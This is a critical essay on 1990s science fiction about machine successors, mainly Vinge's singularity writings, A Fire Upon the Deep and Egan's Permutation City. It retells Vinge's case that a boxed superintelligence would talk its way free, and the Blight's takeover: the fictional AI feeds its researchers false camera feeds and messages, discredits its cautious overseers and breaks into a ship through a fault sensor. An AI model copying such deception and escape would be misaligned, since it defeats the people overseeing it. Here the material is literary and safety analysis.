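# Machine successors in the science fiction of the 1990s, and the readers who went into AI safety

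## What the novels were about and how to compare them

In the 1990s several science fiction writers, chief among them Vernor Vinge, Greg Egan and Iain M. Banks, published novels in which minds running on computers replace humanity as the leading intelligence. Some of these minds began as people, while others were invented and came to surpass their inventors. In some of the books humans die out, in some they join the machines, and in some they live on in comfort while machines run everything. A few readers later worked on artificial intelligence, or on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from harming people. The best documented is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found AI safety as a field.

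A *machine successor* is a mind running on computers, or a civilization of such minds, that takes over humanity's leading position. A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. A successor need not be a superintelligence, because a few billion ordinary human minds running as fast software might displace biological humans through speed and numbers alone.

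Such minds are *uploads*, copies of a person's mind taken from the brain and run as software. The idea rests on the unproven philosophical assumption that a mind consists in how the brain's parts interact, not in what they are made of. If so, a detailed enough scan and a program that reproduces those interactions should produce someone with the original's memories and character. SF Encyclopedia's *Upload* entry cites forerunners from the 1940s and a clear case in Frederik Pohl's "The Schematic Man" (1969), whose protagonist encodes himself as a computer program; by the 1990s the device was close to a cliché. The entry also raises the long-standing doubt about whether copied information about a brain amounts to the person at all. Novelists have found at least as much material in the consequences if it does. Whoever controls the computer can pause, duplicate, speed up or alter an upload. An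 upload's welfare also depends on its hardware, which is why the Copies in Egan's *Permutation City* worry about processing power.

This section distinguishes two outcomes. In *replacement*, machines take humanity's place, and humans die out or cease to matter. An early example is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers kill every human but one. In *absorption*, humans become part of the new civilization, willingly or not. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), for example, intelligent cells spread through the population and take people into their collective. SF Encyclopedia's *Transcendence* entry ranks the novel among the classic treatments of that theme. Bear's cells are biological, but stories about machines can follow the same pattern.

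### Vinge's essay of 1993

One of the novelists, Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, also wrote the best-known argument that something of this kind would really happen. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the word "singularity" for the idea on a conference panel in 1982, then in a short piece for *Omni* in January 1983. He made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

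Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and smarter than any person. A large network, together with its users, might become such a mind without anyone planning it. People and computers might become so closely linked that the combination counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2013) still called that range reasonable in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes he had added in 2003.

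Vinge expected the human era to end soon after that because superhuman minds would think so much faster. He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run experiments in their heads instead of in the world. Minds that ran them faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the other animals, and they could design even better minds. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965. He added that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge thought that condition was hopeless, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

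The argument relies heavily on its analogy with evolution, which does not show how hard each improvement will be. If every gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to find, the loop slows down. Vinge's own favourite objection, in the 2003 notes, was that people might get the hardware but never learn to organize it, because software projects fail as they grow.

Vinge thought that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also had no faith in keeping the machine locked up, which K. Eric Drexler, the writer on nanotechnology, had proposed. He compared the machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Given a few years of his own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened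 to set him free. Vinge thought built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competitors would build the unrestricted one.

That last argument assumes that making a machine safe means limiting what it can do. A machine that already wanted good things for people would need fewer limits. Vinge touched on this possibility only in passing, but several of the novelists explored it.

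He thought steering the process was more promising than trying to prevent it. Humans start it, so they can set its initial conditions, although, as with an avalanche, they may not know which nudge is the right one. In the 2003 notes he wrote that the chances of success depended on how fast the change happened. A "soft takeoff" would last decades and leave time for planning and experiment, while a "hard takeoff" would take only a few hundred hours. The worst hard takeoff would come from an arms race between two states. If things went badly, humans might go extinct, but he was not sure that was the most frightening outcome. Larger minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some of them so single-minded that they would be put in a mental hospital today.

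Still, Vinge told Richard Marshall in a later interview that the singularity would probably be very good for humanity and that nuclear war was the thing to avoid.

### Writing minds smarter than the author

Vinge believed that science fiction writers had felt the problem before anyone else. In 1993 he wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who seriously try to work out what technology will do, were increasingly meeting "an opaque wall across the future" because their predictions led to superhuman minds, and soon. They had once been able to place such minds millions of years away. Now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he liked grand stories of that kind and found it sad that neither he nor his audience was equipped for them.

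Part of the difficulty is logical. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to write, says in his wording that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* page makes the same point with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it did. But a spectator who cannot predict any of its moves may still be confident that it will win. Similarly, a novelist cannot work out a superintelligence's plans but can describe its aims and the world it leaves behind.

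Some of Vinge's critics doubted that the wall was so opaque. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many capable people. In his reply, Vinge kept his intuition but conceded a good deal. He thought the milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", was still very credible. He also described a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but which could draw on extraordinarily good intuition, and such a being could be a character in a novel. The roboticist Hans Moravec, later known for calling intelligent machines humanity's "mind children", had told Vinge in 1982 that anyone riding the curve would find the passage smooth and clear. Vinge recalls the remark in an interview published by Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*.

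In practice most writers looked for ways to avoid depicting what came after the singularity. Vinge spoke of a "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of the plot or at a safe distance from it. The crudest is a catastrophe, and in 1983 he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In his own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial years in stasis, or suspended time, and return to an Earth with nobody on it. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, the book implies that humanity had its singularity while they were away. The characters have little way to tell whether humanity was replaced or absorbed.

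Other authors tell the story through people the change passed by, such as those who are immune in *Blood Music*. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge altered physics so that superintelligence is possible only in the outer zones of the galaxy. He set its prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), some 30,000 years earlier. Salon (1999) noted with some surprise that computers in the prequel have not yet become sentient.

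These devices make the novels harder to read as arguments. A story needs characters its readers can follow, so humans, or minds much like them, tend to be around at the end. Often they survive because the plot needs them, and then their survival is poor evidence of what the author expected from real machines. It is worth looking in each book for a reason for their survival that would hold outside the story.

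### Descent, values and fate

Vinge's best case in 1993 was that humans would become their own successors, that knowing their human origins would temper any injustice that occurred, and that they would be kind to people who stayed unchanged. These three hopes suggest three questions for comparing the novels, though neither Vinge nor the other novelists set the questions out as a scheme.

The question of *descent* is where the successors come from: scanned brains, a laboratory, an accident or another species. The question of *values* is what they want and why. A successor is a *bearer of human values* if it cares, for its own reasons, about what people care about, such as kindness, curiosity, freedom and the relief of suffering. Following rules, as Asimov's robots do, is not enough, because a machine that is kind only under orders will stop being kind when the orders stop. The "why" matters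 because an author can simply declare the machines benevolent or can explain how they became so and why it lasts. The question of *fate* is what happens to the people who do not change.

Machines can descend from humans without sharing their values, though the two are easy to confuse because children tend to take after their parents. Suppose a shipping company scans its best scheduler and runs ten thousand copies of her. Every month the managers delete the copies that ask for time off, miss their families or argue, and duplicate the rest. After a few hundred rounds, the remaining copies only want ships to leave on time. They grow rich, buy the coasts and clear the towns to make room for docks. They all descend from a human being in an unbroken line, but she would recognize nothing of herself in them except her job.

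Now suppose that a hospital commissions a program to assign its beds, written from scratch with no brain scan anywhere in it. The designers manage to give the program a concern for the patients that does not depend on instructions. As its abilities grow it takes an interest in their music and their quarrels, and it defends their right to ignore its advice. It has no human ancestor, and it is a bearer of human values. (How the designers managed this is of course the hard part, and the example just assumes it.)

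Vinge never quite settled whether a mind built from nothing would make a better successor than one that grew out of humans. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that humans carry millions of years of deadly competition with them, and that a mind built from nothing might be much gentler than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He also doubted that even a single person's values would survive enough growth. A mind that means to live indefinitely has to keep getting larger, and he questioned whether it could eventually have any fellow-feeling with the soul it started as. Yet in the interview with Marshall, he was drawn to the routes that keep people involved, because they let humans guide the transition and because he thought humans capable of a lot of moral improvement.

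The fate of humans can also differ from what the machines' values would suggest. Machines indifferent to people might leave them in peace because they prefer to live somewhere else. Vinge suggested the surface of a neutron star, where data rates would be higher. Machines that are fond of people might still arrange people's lives for them, and even let them believe that humans are in charge.

Most of the main novels date from between 1992 and 1998. Banks began his Culture series in 1987 and continued it through the 1990s. Roger Williams wrote his novel in 1994, but it reached the public only later. Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out a year before his talk.

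| Work | Author | Date | The machine minds in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Culture series | Iain M. Banks | from 1987 | Minds, superintelligent AIs that run ships and habitats |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Vernor Vinge | 1992 | Powers, superintelligences of the outermost galaxy |
| *Permutation City* | Greg Egan | 1994 | Copies, which are uploaded people |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Roger Williams | written 1994, published later | A single superintelligent computer |
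| *Diaspora* | Greg Egan | 1997 | A civilization of people living as software |
| *The Cassini Division* | Ken MacLeod | 1998 | Uploads that have left humanity behind |

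## Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep: a galaxy where only some regions allow superintelligence

Vinge first wrote about the singularity by leaving it out of the story. In *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters miss it because they are inside "bobbles", spherical force fields that stop time, when everybody else vanishes in the twenty-third century. Fifty million years later, according to Kirkus Reviews, a survivor named Yelen Korolev is trying to gather the others into a society that can last. According to Publishers Weekly's 1988 review, there are about 300 survivors, and they still argue hotly over what happened.

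The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a scholarly study of science fiction, goes through the characters' theories. They consider alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war, but Vinge has each explanation fail. One character reasons from old trends instead. Almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years, and by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself. The character guesses that by the middle of that century they could reach any goal they could state clearly. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but none that an earlier person could have understood, so on this view "extinction" is the wrong word for what happened to them.

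The evidence for this theory is thin. It rests mainly on the failure of the other explanations, and a trend that has lasted two thousand years can still stop. If the guess is right, the successors descended from humans who enhanced themselves, but neither the survivors nor the reader can learn what the successors wanted. Vinge could not say more without portraying the superhuman minds directly.

### The zones of thought

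In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of physics so that superhuman minds and ordinary people could exist in the same story. His galaxy has four concentric zones, which roughly follow the distribution of its mass. How well a mind or a machine works depends on its zone.

| Zone | Where it lies | Thought and computing | Travel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unthinking Depths | The galactic core | Almost no intelligence, living or artificial | Crews lose the wits to run their ships |
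| Slow Zone | Around the core, including Earth | Human-level living minds, but no truly intelligent machines | Slower than light |
| Beyond | The outer galaxy | Machines about as intelligent as people | Faster than light, and faster still further out |
| Transcend | The outermost reaches and the dark past them | Superintelligence | Faster than light, with computer networks between the stars |

Sources differ on how intelligent a machine can be in the Beyond. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry says superhuman AIs can exist there, while *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the prequel, says AIs there can at most match human intelligence. The novel is closer to the essay. Its heroine, Ravna Bergsndot, reflects that anyone who wants to build a truly superhuman mind has to go to the Transcend, although some creatures near the top of the Beyond come close.

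Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone, has experienced the effects of its lower boundary. He joined a fleet of twenty ships that headed for the core, expecting to find the oldest civilizations where the stars are closest together. Over a thousand years and 250 light-years, the ships dropped out of contact one after another. The crews blamed faulty components because nobody suspected the region itself. Pham reckons that he and his shipmates were down to an IQ of about 60 when they started fiddling with the life support, which probably killed them. He tells Ravna all this after his revival in the Beyond.

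In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge explains that about a quarter of his manuscript consisted of hidden comments, mostly addressed to himself, which an electronic edition later made public. In one of them he doubts the physics of his galaxy and worries that human-level machines ought to be possible in the Slow Zone after all. His solution was to make the limit a practical one, since building such a machine there from scratch would take more computing time than a Slow Zone civilization normally has before it dies out.

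*A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) says the zones freed Vinge from strict extrapolation while keeping his universe consistent. The critic John Clute (2020), in his *Introduction* to a reissue of the novel, traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had been dulling every brain on Earth. Vinge extended the idea to a whole galaxy divided into such regions. Clute thinks Vinge was the only writer then reviving space opera who built a galaxy truly fit for telling stories in.

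The zones also imply a forecast for the real galaxy. Ravna compares the Beyond and everything below it to a deep ocean. The Powers, the superintelligences of the Transcend, live at the surface. They fish, and they sometimes poison the upper waters, but they cannot easily reach the creatures further down. Without the zones, she says, human-level intelligence would probably not exist. Humans survive in the book because of a barrier that nobody has any reason to expect in the real galaxy, and by Ravna's reasoning there would be few people or none without it.

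### How the researchers wake the Blight

The prologue of Vinge (1992) follows a small party from Straumli Realm, a human civilization high in the Beyond. They have found an archive just inside the Transcend that dropped off the interstellar networks perhaps five billion years ago. They bring their families, set up schools, and plan to stay one to five years, learn a secret or two that will make Straum rich, and then sell the location. The plan seems safe to them because the archive is only a library with no working machinery, and they will read it with their own computers.

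The researchers follow recipes in the archive to build a local network faster than anything at home, then use more recipes to extend it. The network becomes superhuman, and they barely notice. It does not need to be conscious to do so. The narrator remarks that self-awareness is overrated and that most automation works better as part of a larger whole. The researchers' safeguards are part of the trap. No supply ship has called for six months, a precaution the archive suggested early on. By the time a few of the researchers become suspicious, the new mind, later called the Blight, controls what they see on every camera and in every message from home.

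Sjana and Arne Olsndot conspire anyway, with unexpected help from two programs in the network that began a few weeks earlier as copies of them. Almost half of the humans escape in two ships, a frigate and a freighter full of children in suspended animation. At the last moment, the Blight finds an inventory record of a data container on the frigate. It has no weapon that can reach the ship, so it flickers a communications laser over the hull until it hits a fault sensor, whose alarms the ship's software must process. Through that sensor it gets into the ship's computers. It is too late to stop the jump, but the jump fails and destroys the frigate. The freighter, which the Blight lets go, is carrying the only thing in the archive that can kill the Blight.

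Later in the book Pham asks how the researchers failed, since their laboratory was remote, they knew the danger, and they could have stopped as soon as anything departed from the records. Blueshell, an alien trader, answers that nobody can properly examine such recipes outside the Transcend, because they run only there, and once they run on machines built to their own specifications, they can become sentient. Ravna adds that the early programs would have behaved well. Then, as they leaked into the laboratory's network, they would have made the most cautious staff look incompetent and invented emergencies whose solution was always a more powerful machine with fewer safeguards. The humans may have been dead or "rewritten" before the programs were even superhuman.

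The argument's first step is that a design like this can be tested only where it is dangerous. That depends heavily on the zones, since none of them lets the design run at full strength without being able to do harm. Ravna's step is more general. Any inspection fails if the thing being inspected can alter the instruments and discredit the inspectors, which takes only access and some skill. But Vinge makes the disaster easier to bring about by having an enemy write the recipes. People who designed their own machine might make terrible mistakes, but they would not start from a blueprint written to deceive them. Ravna blames bad luck and "criminal incompetence", and she knows that cases this bad are rare.

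In Vinge's earliest draft, Straum was an empire that released the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war, which is close to the arms race he feared. He dropped that version because the plot around it was weak, then worried in a margin note that the new one seemed to disparage the pursuit of wealth. In both versions, the researchers know roughly what they are risking and think the prize is worth it.

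### What the Blight wants and why the other Powers leave people alone

Blueshell, who was at Straum soon after the laboratory's supposed success, noticed that certain officials had changed, as if they had become somebody else's fingers. The Blight rules by spreading through ordinary communication channels, taking over whoever is in authority, and using whole populations as parts of itself. SF Encyclopedia first calls the civilizations destroyed, then changes this to absorbed in the same sentence. "Absorbed" is the better word, although this is about the worst form of absorption, since the bodies go on living and working while the people in them no longer decide anything.

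Strange Horizons explains that the inhabitants of the Beyond call a Power a Perversion when it turns back toward the rest of the galaxy with malign intent. Most Powers never turn back. Ravna says they are by turns malevolent, playful or indifferent, and that nearly all of them have better things to do than exterminate cockroaches in the wild. Few stay in touch for more than five or ten years. Relay, the communications hub where she works, has a customer in the Transcend that has lasted eleven, and the marketing department jokingly calls it Old One.

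Nobody in the Beyond knows why the Powers vanish. They may lose interest, turn into something else, or die. Ravna guesses that intelligence goes with flexibility. Animals change only as fast as evolution allows, and peoples at the human level reach the limits of their zone within a few thousand years. In the Transcend, change can come so fast that it destroys those who began it, so she is not surprised that the Powers do not last either.

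If she is right, the main protection against a hostile superintelligence is that it will soon stop being hostile. The Blight does not change in this way. An intelligence company following the crisis reports that it has seen no internal evolution in the Blight, which makes it in some ways less than a Power, and that it may never lose interest in ruling. The company imagines the whole upper Beyond permanently reduced to a single mind.

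Vinge treats this fixity as abnormal, which is open to question. A mind with a goal has a reason to avoid changes that would make it drop the goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve it. By that reasoning, a superintelligence with a settled goal might keep it for a very long time, and the restless Powers would be the unusual ones. The novel's only support for Vinge's view is Ravna's guess, and she knows of a million rival explanations, thousands of them supposedly from the Powers themselves.

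Vinge found it hard to write the Blight from the inside. He admits at the start of the prologue that "even the omniscient viewpoint quails", and in a note beside one passage he wrote that he didn't want a Blight point of view at all. When the Blight wins its first fight, he gives it human emotions, including elation, horror and suspicion, but labels them an approximation and then settles on "simple hunger" as more accurate. The Blight's tactics are ingenious, but any reader can understand its aim, which is to spread and never lose again.

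Fear of the Blight does almost as much harm as the Blight itself. On the Known Net, the message system that links the Beyond's civilizations, a theory circulates that the Blight spreads through humans. Believers assemble a fleet and destroy Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilization in the Beyond.

### The Skroderiders, and what Countermeasure costs

Ravna and Pham set out after the freighter in a ship owned by Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk, who travel with them. Blueshell and Greenstalk are Skroderiders, plantlike beings that naturally hardly move and barely form new memories. Each rides a *skrode*, a wheeled cart that gives it mobility and a short-term memory. The carts go back more than a billion years (Clute says five billion), and the Riders are among the few peoples of the Beyond that have stayed stable for so long, which at first seems like a charming oddity.

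At a port called Harmonious Repose, other Riders subvert Greenstalk, and she leads the crew into an ambush. Blueshell confirms that she did not appear to be acting under compulsion. According to SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Pham concludes that an earlier Blight designed the Riders and their carts as its tools billions of years ago. Blueshell, who had not known this, is terrified because a touch might turn any member of his species into a servant of the Blight.

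Blueshell and Greenstalk have traded honestly for almost two hundred years, but a hidden weakness that nobody has used yet would not show in their behaviour. Blueshell cannot vouch for himself either, since he never knew it was there. Pham therefore has good grounds to lock the Riders out of the ship's controls. The lockout slows repairs, because Blueshell now has to explain each one instead of showing how to do it, and the fleets behind them gain a little each day. In the end Blueshell dies rescuing a human child, and Greenstalk helps Ravna land the damaged ship. The Riders' friendship was real, but so was the flaw, and Pham could not learn by watching them whether the Blight could still get at them.

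Pham is a designed being too. Old One built his body from several corpses and revived one man's mind in it, then let him suspect that his memories were fake, because he was too strong-willed to control without that doubt. When the Blight kills Old One partway through the story, the dying Old One packs what it can of itself into Pham's head.

The freighter has landed at the bottom of the Beyond, on a planet whose natives are packs of doglike animals, each pack a single person. The ship's cargo includes *Countermeasure*, a mouldlike device without consciousness. Pham guides the device as it draws power from the local sun, which goes dark. The boundary of the Slow Zone first falls back, which lets the Blight's ships speed up, and then surges outward past them. The fleet is still thirty light-years away, and Ravna's kinsmen have already died destroying every ship in it that could travel fast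 below the speed of light, so the remaining ships now need a thousand years to arrive. Pham dies while joined to the device.

Pham does not know how far the surge will reach, perhaps a thousand light-years or ten thousand. Wherever it does, thinking machines and faster-than-light travel stop working, and civilizations that cannot live without them collapse. Ravna expects a million of these civilizations to die. The dead number in the trillions, and most had no part in the conflict. EBSCO's reference article says the galaxy is saved while much of high civilization is "set back for some period of time", but in the novel the dying Pham understands that the affected region is now as deep in the Slow Zone as Earth, and just as permanently.

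Nobody consulted those civilizations, and Ravna learns what the device does only while it is doing it. Countermeasure defeats the Blight by removing the conditions under which such a mind can exist, not by outwitting it. It also removes everything else that needed those conditions. The defeat may not be final, because the threat remains in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011).

### People who do the work of machines

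*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place wholly inside the Slow Zone. Its characters have no way of knowing that the zones exist, and they simply accept that some old ambitions failed. According to TV Tropes, their "Age of Failed Dreams" was the period when humanity found that faster-than-light travel, immortality and strong AI (a machine with a mind as capable as a person's) were all out of reach. People live for about five hundred years and travel between the stars more slowly than light. Their software is so old and has so many layers that "programmer-archaeologist" is a profession in demand, according to *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011).

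One of the novel's two human factions, the Emergents, has found a substitute for AI. They infect people with a controlled form of a brain disease called mindrot, which leaves the victim "Focused", or unable to care about anything except an assigned speciality. Usually they Focus students who have trained to become experts, but they also use the disease as a weapon against people they want to control. The Focused translate, program and analyse data with a concentration no free person could match. They are slaves, and the Emergents cannot always reverse the process.

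Machines pose no danger to humans in this book, but some humans are used as machine parts. The Emergents want tireless, obedient intelligence before the technology for it exists, so they use human minds, the only ones available. In 1993 Vinge had imagined superhuman minds keeping single-minded components of roughly human ability, whereas here ordinary humans turn one another into such components. The people this happens to are also the clearest example in his work of someone with a human brain and a human childhood who has lost most human values.

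In an essay posted online in 2026, a reader who had just reread all three novels argues that Vinge had described large language models without ever seeing one. The main evidence is Focus, since the Focused resemble computers that can talk and think, and do much of the work people now give to language models. The essay also finds some of the same faults in them, such as making things up and gaming the measure their masters judge them by. The writer suggests that the likeness probably reflects something real, namely that language models do what part of the human brain does.

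That last step does not follow. Vinge made the Focused out of human experts, and companies train language models on human writing, including that of experts, so the two would share habits whatever goes on inside them. The comparison also leaves out the horror of Focus, which is that the Emergents took away a translator's earlier life. The translator might get that life back, whereas a language model had none to lose. Earth also lies in Vinge's Slow Zone, where his characters believe that strong AI is impossible, and Focus exists in his plot because nobody there managed to build it. A commenter objected that Vinge's AIs had seemed more like agents, which pursue goals of their own, than like language models. The writer replied that people build agents out of language models, but conceded that the resemblance is mostly confined to the Slow Zone.

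The essay's comparison of present-day AI with *The Children of the Sky* is stronger, because it concerns the habits of the people who use AI and needs no theory about what goes on inside a language model. The children from the freighter grew up with "thinking tools" almost as capable as a superhuman mind. They are now stuck in the Slow Zone with a ship's computer that the writer rates at about the level of 2022. They think writing an algorithm by hand is for small children and idiots, and they are astonished that they cannot just ask for a cure for a friend's illness. Eventually they rebel, because they want the old tools back whatever the danger. The writer admits to feeling much the same about present-day AI.

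### Where the Powers come from and what they want

Most Powers in *A Fire Upon the Deep* descend from ordinary civilizations of the Beyond that moved up into the Transcend and changed. The people at Relay consider Old One fairly safe partly because they know which people it came from. They treat ancestry as weak evidence about values, since a Power can soon outgrow what its founders wanted. The researchers who built the Blight followed a recipe older than humanity, so it has no human ancestry.

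In the novel, intelligence does not guarantee goodness. Ravna says that people are like dumb animals to the Powers. She lists what people do to animals, from charity to genocide, and says that each has a million elaborations in the Transcend. The novel gives little support for the 2026 essay's claim that the Blight was defeated thanks to superintelligences that care about the people below. Pham says only that there are things that dislike the Blight, and a builder that cared much about the Beyond would hardly have chosen a weapon that kills a million civilizations there. Old One shows some kindness at the end, when its remnant lets Pham know that his memories are real. Vinge compares the gesture to a human petting a loyal dog.

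The best candidates for bearers of human values are the two ghosts in the laboratory's network, which are weeks-old copies of a human couple. They pity the humans, who are going to die, and decide to help while they can. Vinge hoped in 1993 that successors who remembered being human would be kinder. The ghosts fit that hope, but they are destroyed before anyone can see how long their sympathy would last.

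Enormous numbers of people who do not change still live in the Beyond, where they trade, quarrel and send one another unreliable messages. They survive because the Powers are far away and soon lose interest, not because any Power has promised to leave them alone. Those who dislike this arrangement can try to move up to the Transcend, where they become either Powers or prey. Whole civilizations regularly make the attempt.

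## Egan's Permutation City: uploaded people who can edit what they want

Vinge kept his superintelligences at a distance because he could not write their thoughts. Greg Egan avoids this difficulty in *Permutation City* because his successors are uploads of ordinary people, no cleverer than before. They think at least seventeen times more slowly than anyone outside the computer, but they can open a menu and change what they want.

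Egan, an Australian, said in *Piffle interview* (Farr, 1997) that he had a mathematics degree and had worked as a programmer, mostly in jobs supporting medical research. Uploading in his novel also begins in medicine.

### Life on rented hardware

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) opens in 2045. By then doctors have long used computer models of patients to test drugs and rehearse operations, and scanners can record every connection in a living brain. In 2024 John Vines, a Boston neurosurgeon, ran a conscious model of himself, the first *Copy*. It said that this was like being buried alive and asked him to get it out. Vines shut it down, then repeated the demonstration several times, reasoning that rerunning exactly the same program could not cause any additional distress.

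The software models a Copy's neurons in detail and fakes nearly everything else. It simulates the taste of toast but not its molecules, and the people in the street are recordings that feel as hard as steel. Even the richest Copy runs seventeen times slower than a living brain, so a relative who slows down to spend an afternoon with a dead great-grandfather loses half a week. Using more computers wouldn't help, because splitting the work further would add more communication time than it saved.

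Computing power trades on a world market. The richest Copies own their hardware through foundations, while the rest share processors and move to wherever the price is lowest. Peer, once a marketing executive, runs at best thirty times slower than real time, which makes him unemployable. In November 2050, a weather-control project called Operation Butterfly buys so much capacity that his program stops for more than ten hours, which he learns from a graph.

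Copies are not legally human, though they control most of their old wealth through trusts. Thomas Riemann, a dead German banker whose foundation lobbies for reform, expects Copies to have full human rights in Europe by the early 2060s. Paul Durham, a salesman who calls on him, thinks governments will outlaw Copies and seize their assets when computing capacity runs short, because the computers that keep tycoons running could be saving tens of thousands of lives through weather control.

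Every Copy has a "bale-out" option that ends the program, which is required by a technical standard rather than as a right of the Copy. About 98 per cent of Copies are made from people who were very old or terminally ill, yet 15 per cent of these bale out, usually within hours of waking. All Copies of young, healthy people do. Unlike a dying person's Copy, who has no other life to go back to, a healthy person's Copy knows that his original still has the apartment, the money and the marriage, and he can tell himself that baling out is like waking from a dream.

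Durham's first four Copies quit within fifteen minutes of their own time. The fifth tries to quit too, but the release lever comes off in his hand. Durham has disabled it and left a polite note. The Copy at first cannot believe he was capable of this, then accepts that he was. Durham would never have done it to anybody else, but he stopped fearing the Copy's future once it was no longer his own. Although the two men have the same memories and character, one has imprisoned the other within days.

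### Durham's experiments

The trapped Copy agrees to cooperate because he too wants to know what he is. His original runs two identical versions of him, gives both the same sights and sounds, and changes how the computer processes only one of them. Neither version knows which one he is. In each trial, the Copy counts aloud from one to ten.

The first experiment changes how often the computer writes out a complete description of the Copy's brain. Normally it does this a thousand times per second of the Copy's own time. The original lengthens the gap step by step to ten seconds, so that the whole count falls between two descriptions. The idea makes the Copy queasy, but he counts as usual, and the two versions end up identical.

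In the second experiment, the computer goes back to producing a thousand descriptions a second, but out of order. It first works backwards, then does the odd-numbered moments before the even ones, then every tenth moment in ten passes, then every hundredth in a hundred passes. Finally it does all ten thousand moments in a scrambled order. Each time, the Copy counts from one to ten and notices nothing unusual.

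The third experiment also scatters the Copy in space. The original divides him and his room into five hundred sections, runs them on five hundred clusters of processors around the world, and then doubles both numbers. He then splits up the moments too, so machines on different continents compute different parts of the count at once. The Copy reflects that he feels like a man sitting in a room, though he is probably the first planet-sized intelligence on Earth.

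This has a flaw, which Egan admits in *The Dust Theory*, a 2007 page of answers to readers. Nobody could work out the state of a brain ten seconds ahead without computing thousands of states in between. If a computer has to go through the moments in order first, perhaps the experience happens then, and the shuffled version is only a replay. Egan suggests a version that would work, in which the computer goes through the intervening states in an encoding so obscure that no outsider could recognize a brain in it. But this version tests the claim that the encoding doesn't matter, which is weaker than the claim that the order in time doesn't matter.

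The experiments would prove nothing even without the hole. The same equations give the same final state, so the Copy has to report that he noticed nothing, whatever did or did not happen to him in between. He says so during the first experiment, and his original cheerfully agrees, writing on the screen that (1 + 2) + 3 = 1 + (2 + 3). Egan concedes this too, but thinks a man obsessed with the question would still run the experiments in case something surprised him.

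### The dust theory

The Copy reaches his conclusion while walking around his simulated block. In an ordinary brain, each thought helps to cause the next. In the scrambled run, causes and effects inside the computer followed a different order from his thoughts, so he decides that only the pattern of his thoughts, not cause and effect, can hold them together, and a pattern can also arise by chance.

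Imagine a mind that only counts to four and remembers what it has counted. Its four moments contain the records 1, 12, 123 and 1234. A computer produces them in the order 123, 1, 1234, 12. No record shows when the computer wrote it, and each fits only one place in the sequence, so the mind still experiences counting from one to four in order. Now replace the computer with a machine that prints random digits for years. One day it prints 12, a month later 1234, and eventually the other two. If neither the order nor the cause of the records mattered before, neither should matter now, and the mind still counts to four. Recording the experience of a person in a room would take vastly more digits, but the universe contains a great many events. According to the *dust theory*, every pattern of events that contains an observer is real to that observer, however scattered the events are and whether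 or not anyone computes them.

The Copy worries that this is like saying every large rock contains Michelangelo's *David*. He answers that a statue needs someone outside it to pick out its shape from the stone, but a world that contains an observer has someone inside it to connect its parts.

Some readers told Egan that a series of states can be conscious only if each really causes the next. He replied that this misses the point, because in the dust theory there is nothing more to causality than correlations between states. The reply keeps the theory consistent but gives no reason to accept it. Egan himself takes the theory "not very seriously", although he has not heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

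He rejects it because the world is too orderly. Smith (2000) put the same objection in terms of probability in a mailing-list post, *Re: Permutation City*. Most of the possible dust worlds would be random sequences of events with no physical laws, so the chance of living in a consistent one is very low, yet our world looks consistent.

Suppose it takes ten binary digits to describe an observer's next moment, and another thirty to describe everything around the observer. For the observer to carry on as the same person, the ten digits have to follow from the moment before, but the other thirty can be anything. That gives 2³⁰ possible surroundings, or about a billion, and only one of them continues under the same laws. If all of them are equally real, the room should dissolve into static almost at once, and the odds against its lasting two moments are about a billion billion to one.

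This calculation counts every arrangement equally, which the theory's defenders need not accept. A contributor to *getting over dust theory*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that lawful simulations may contain a higher density of observers. If so, that density, rather than the dust, explains why the world is orderly.

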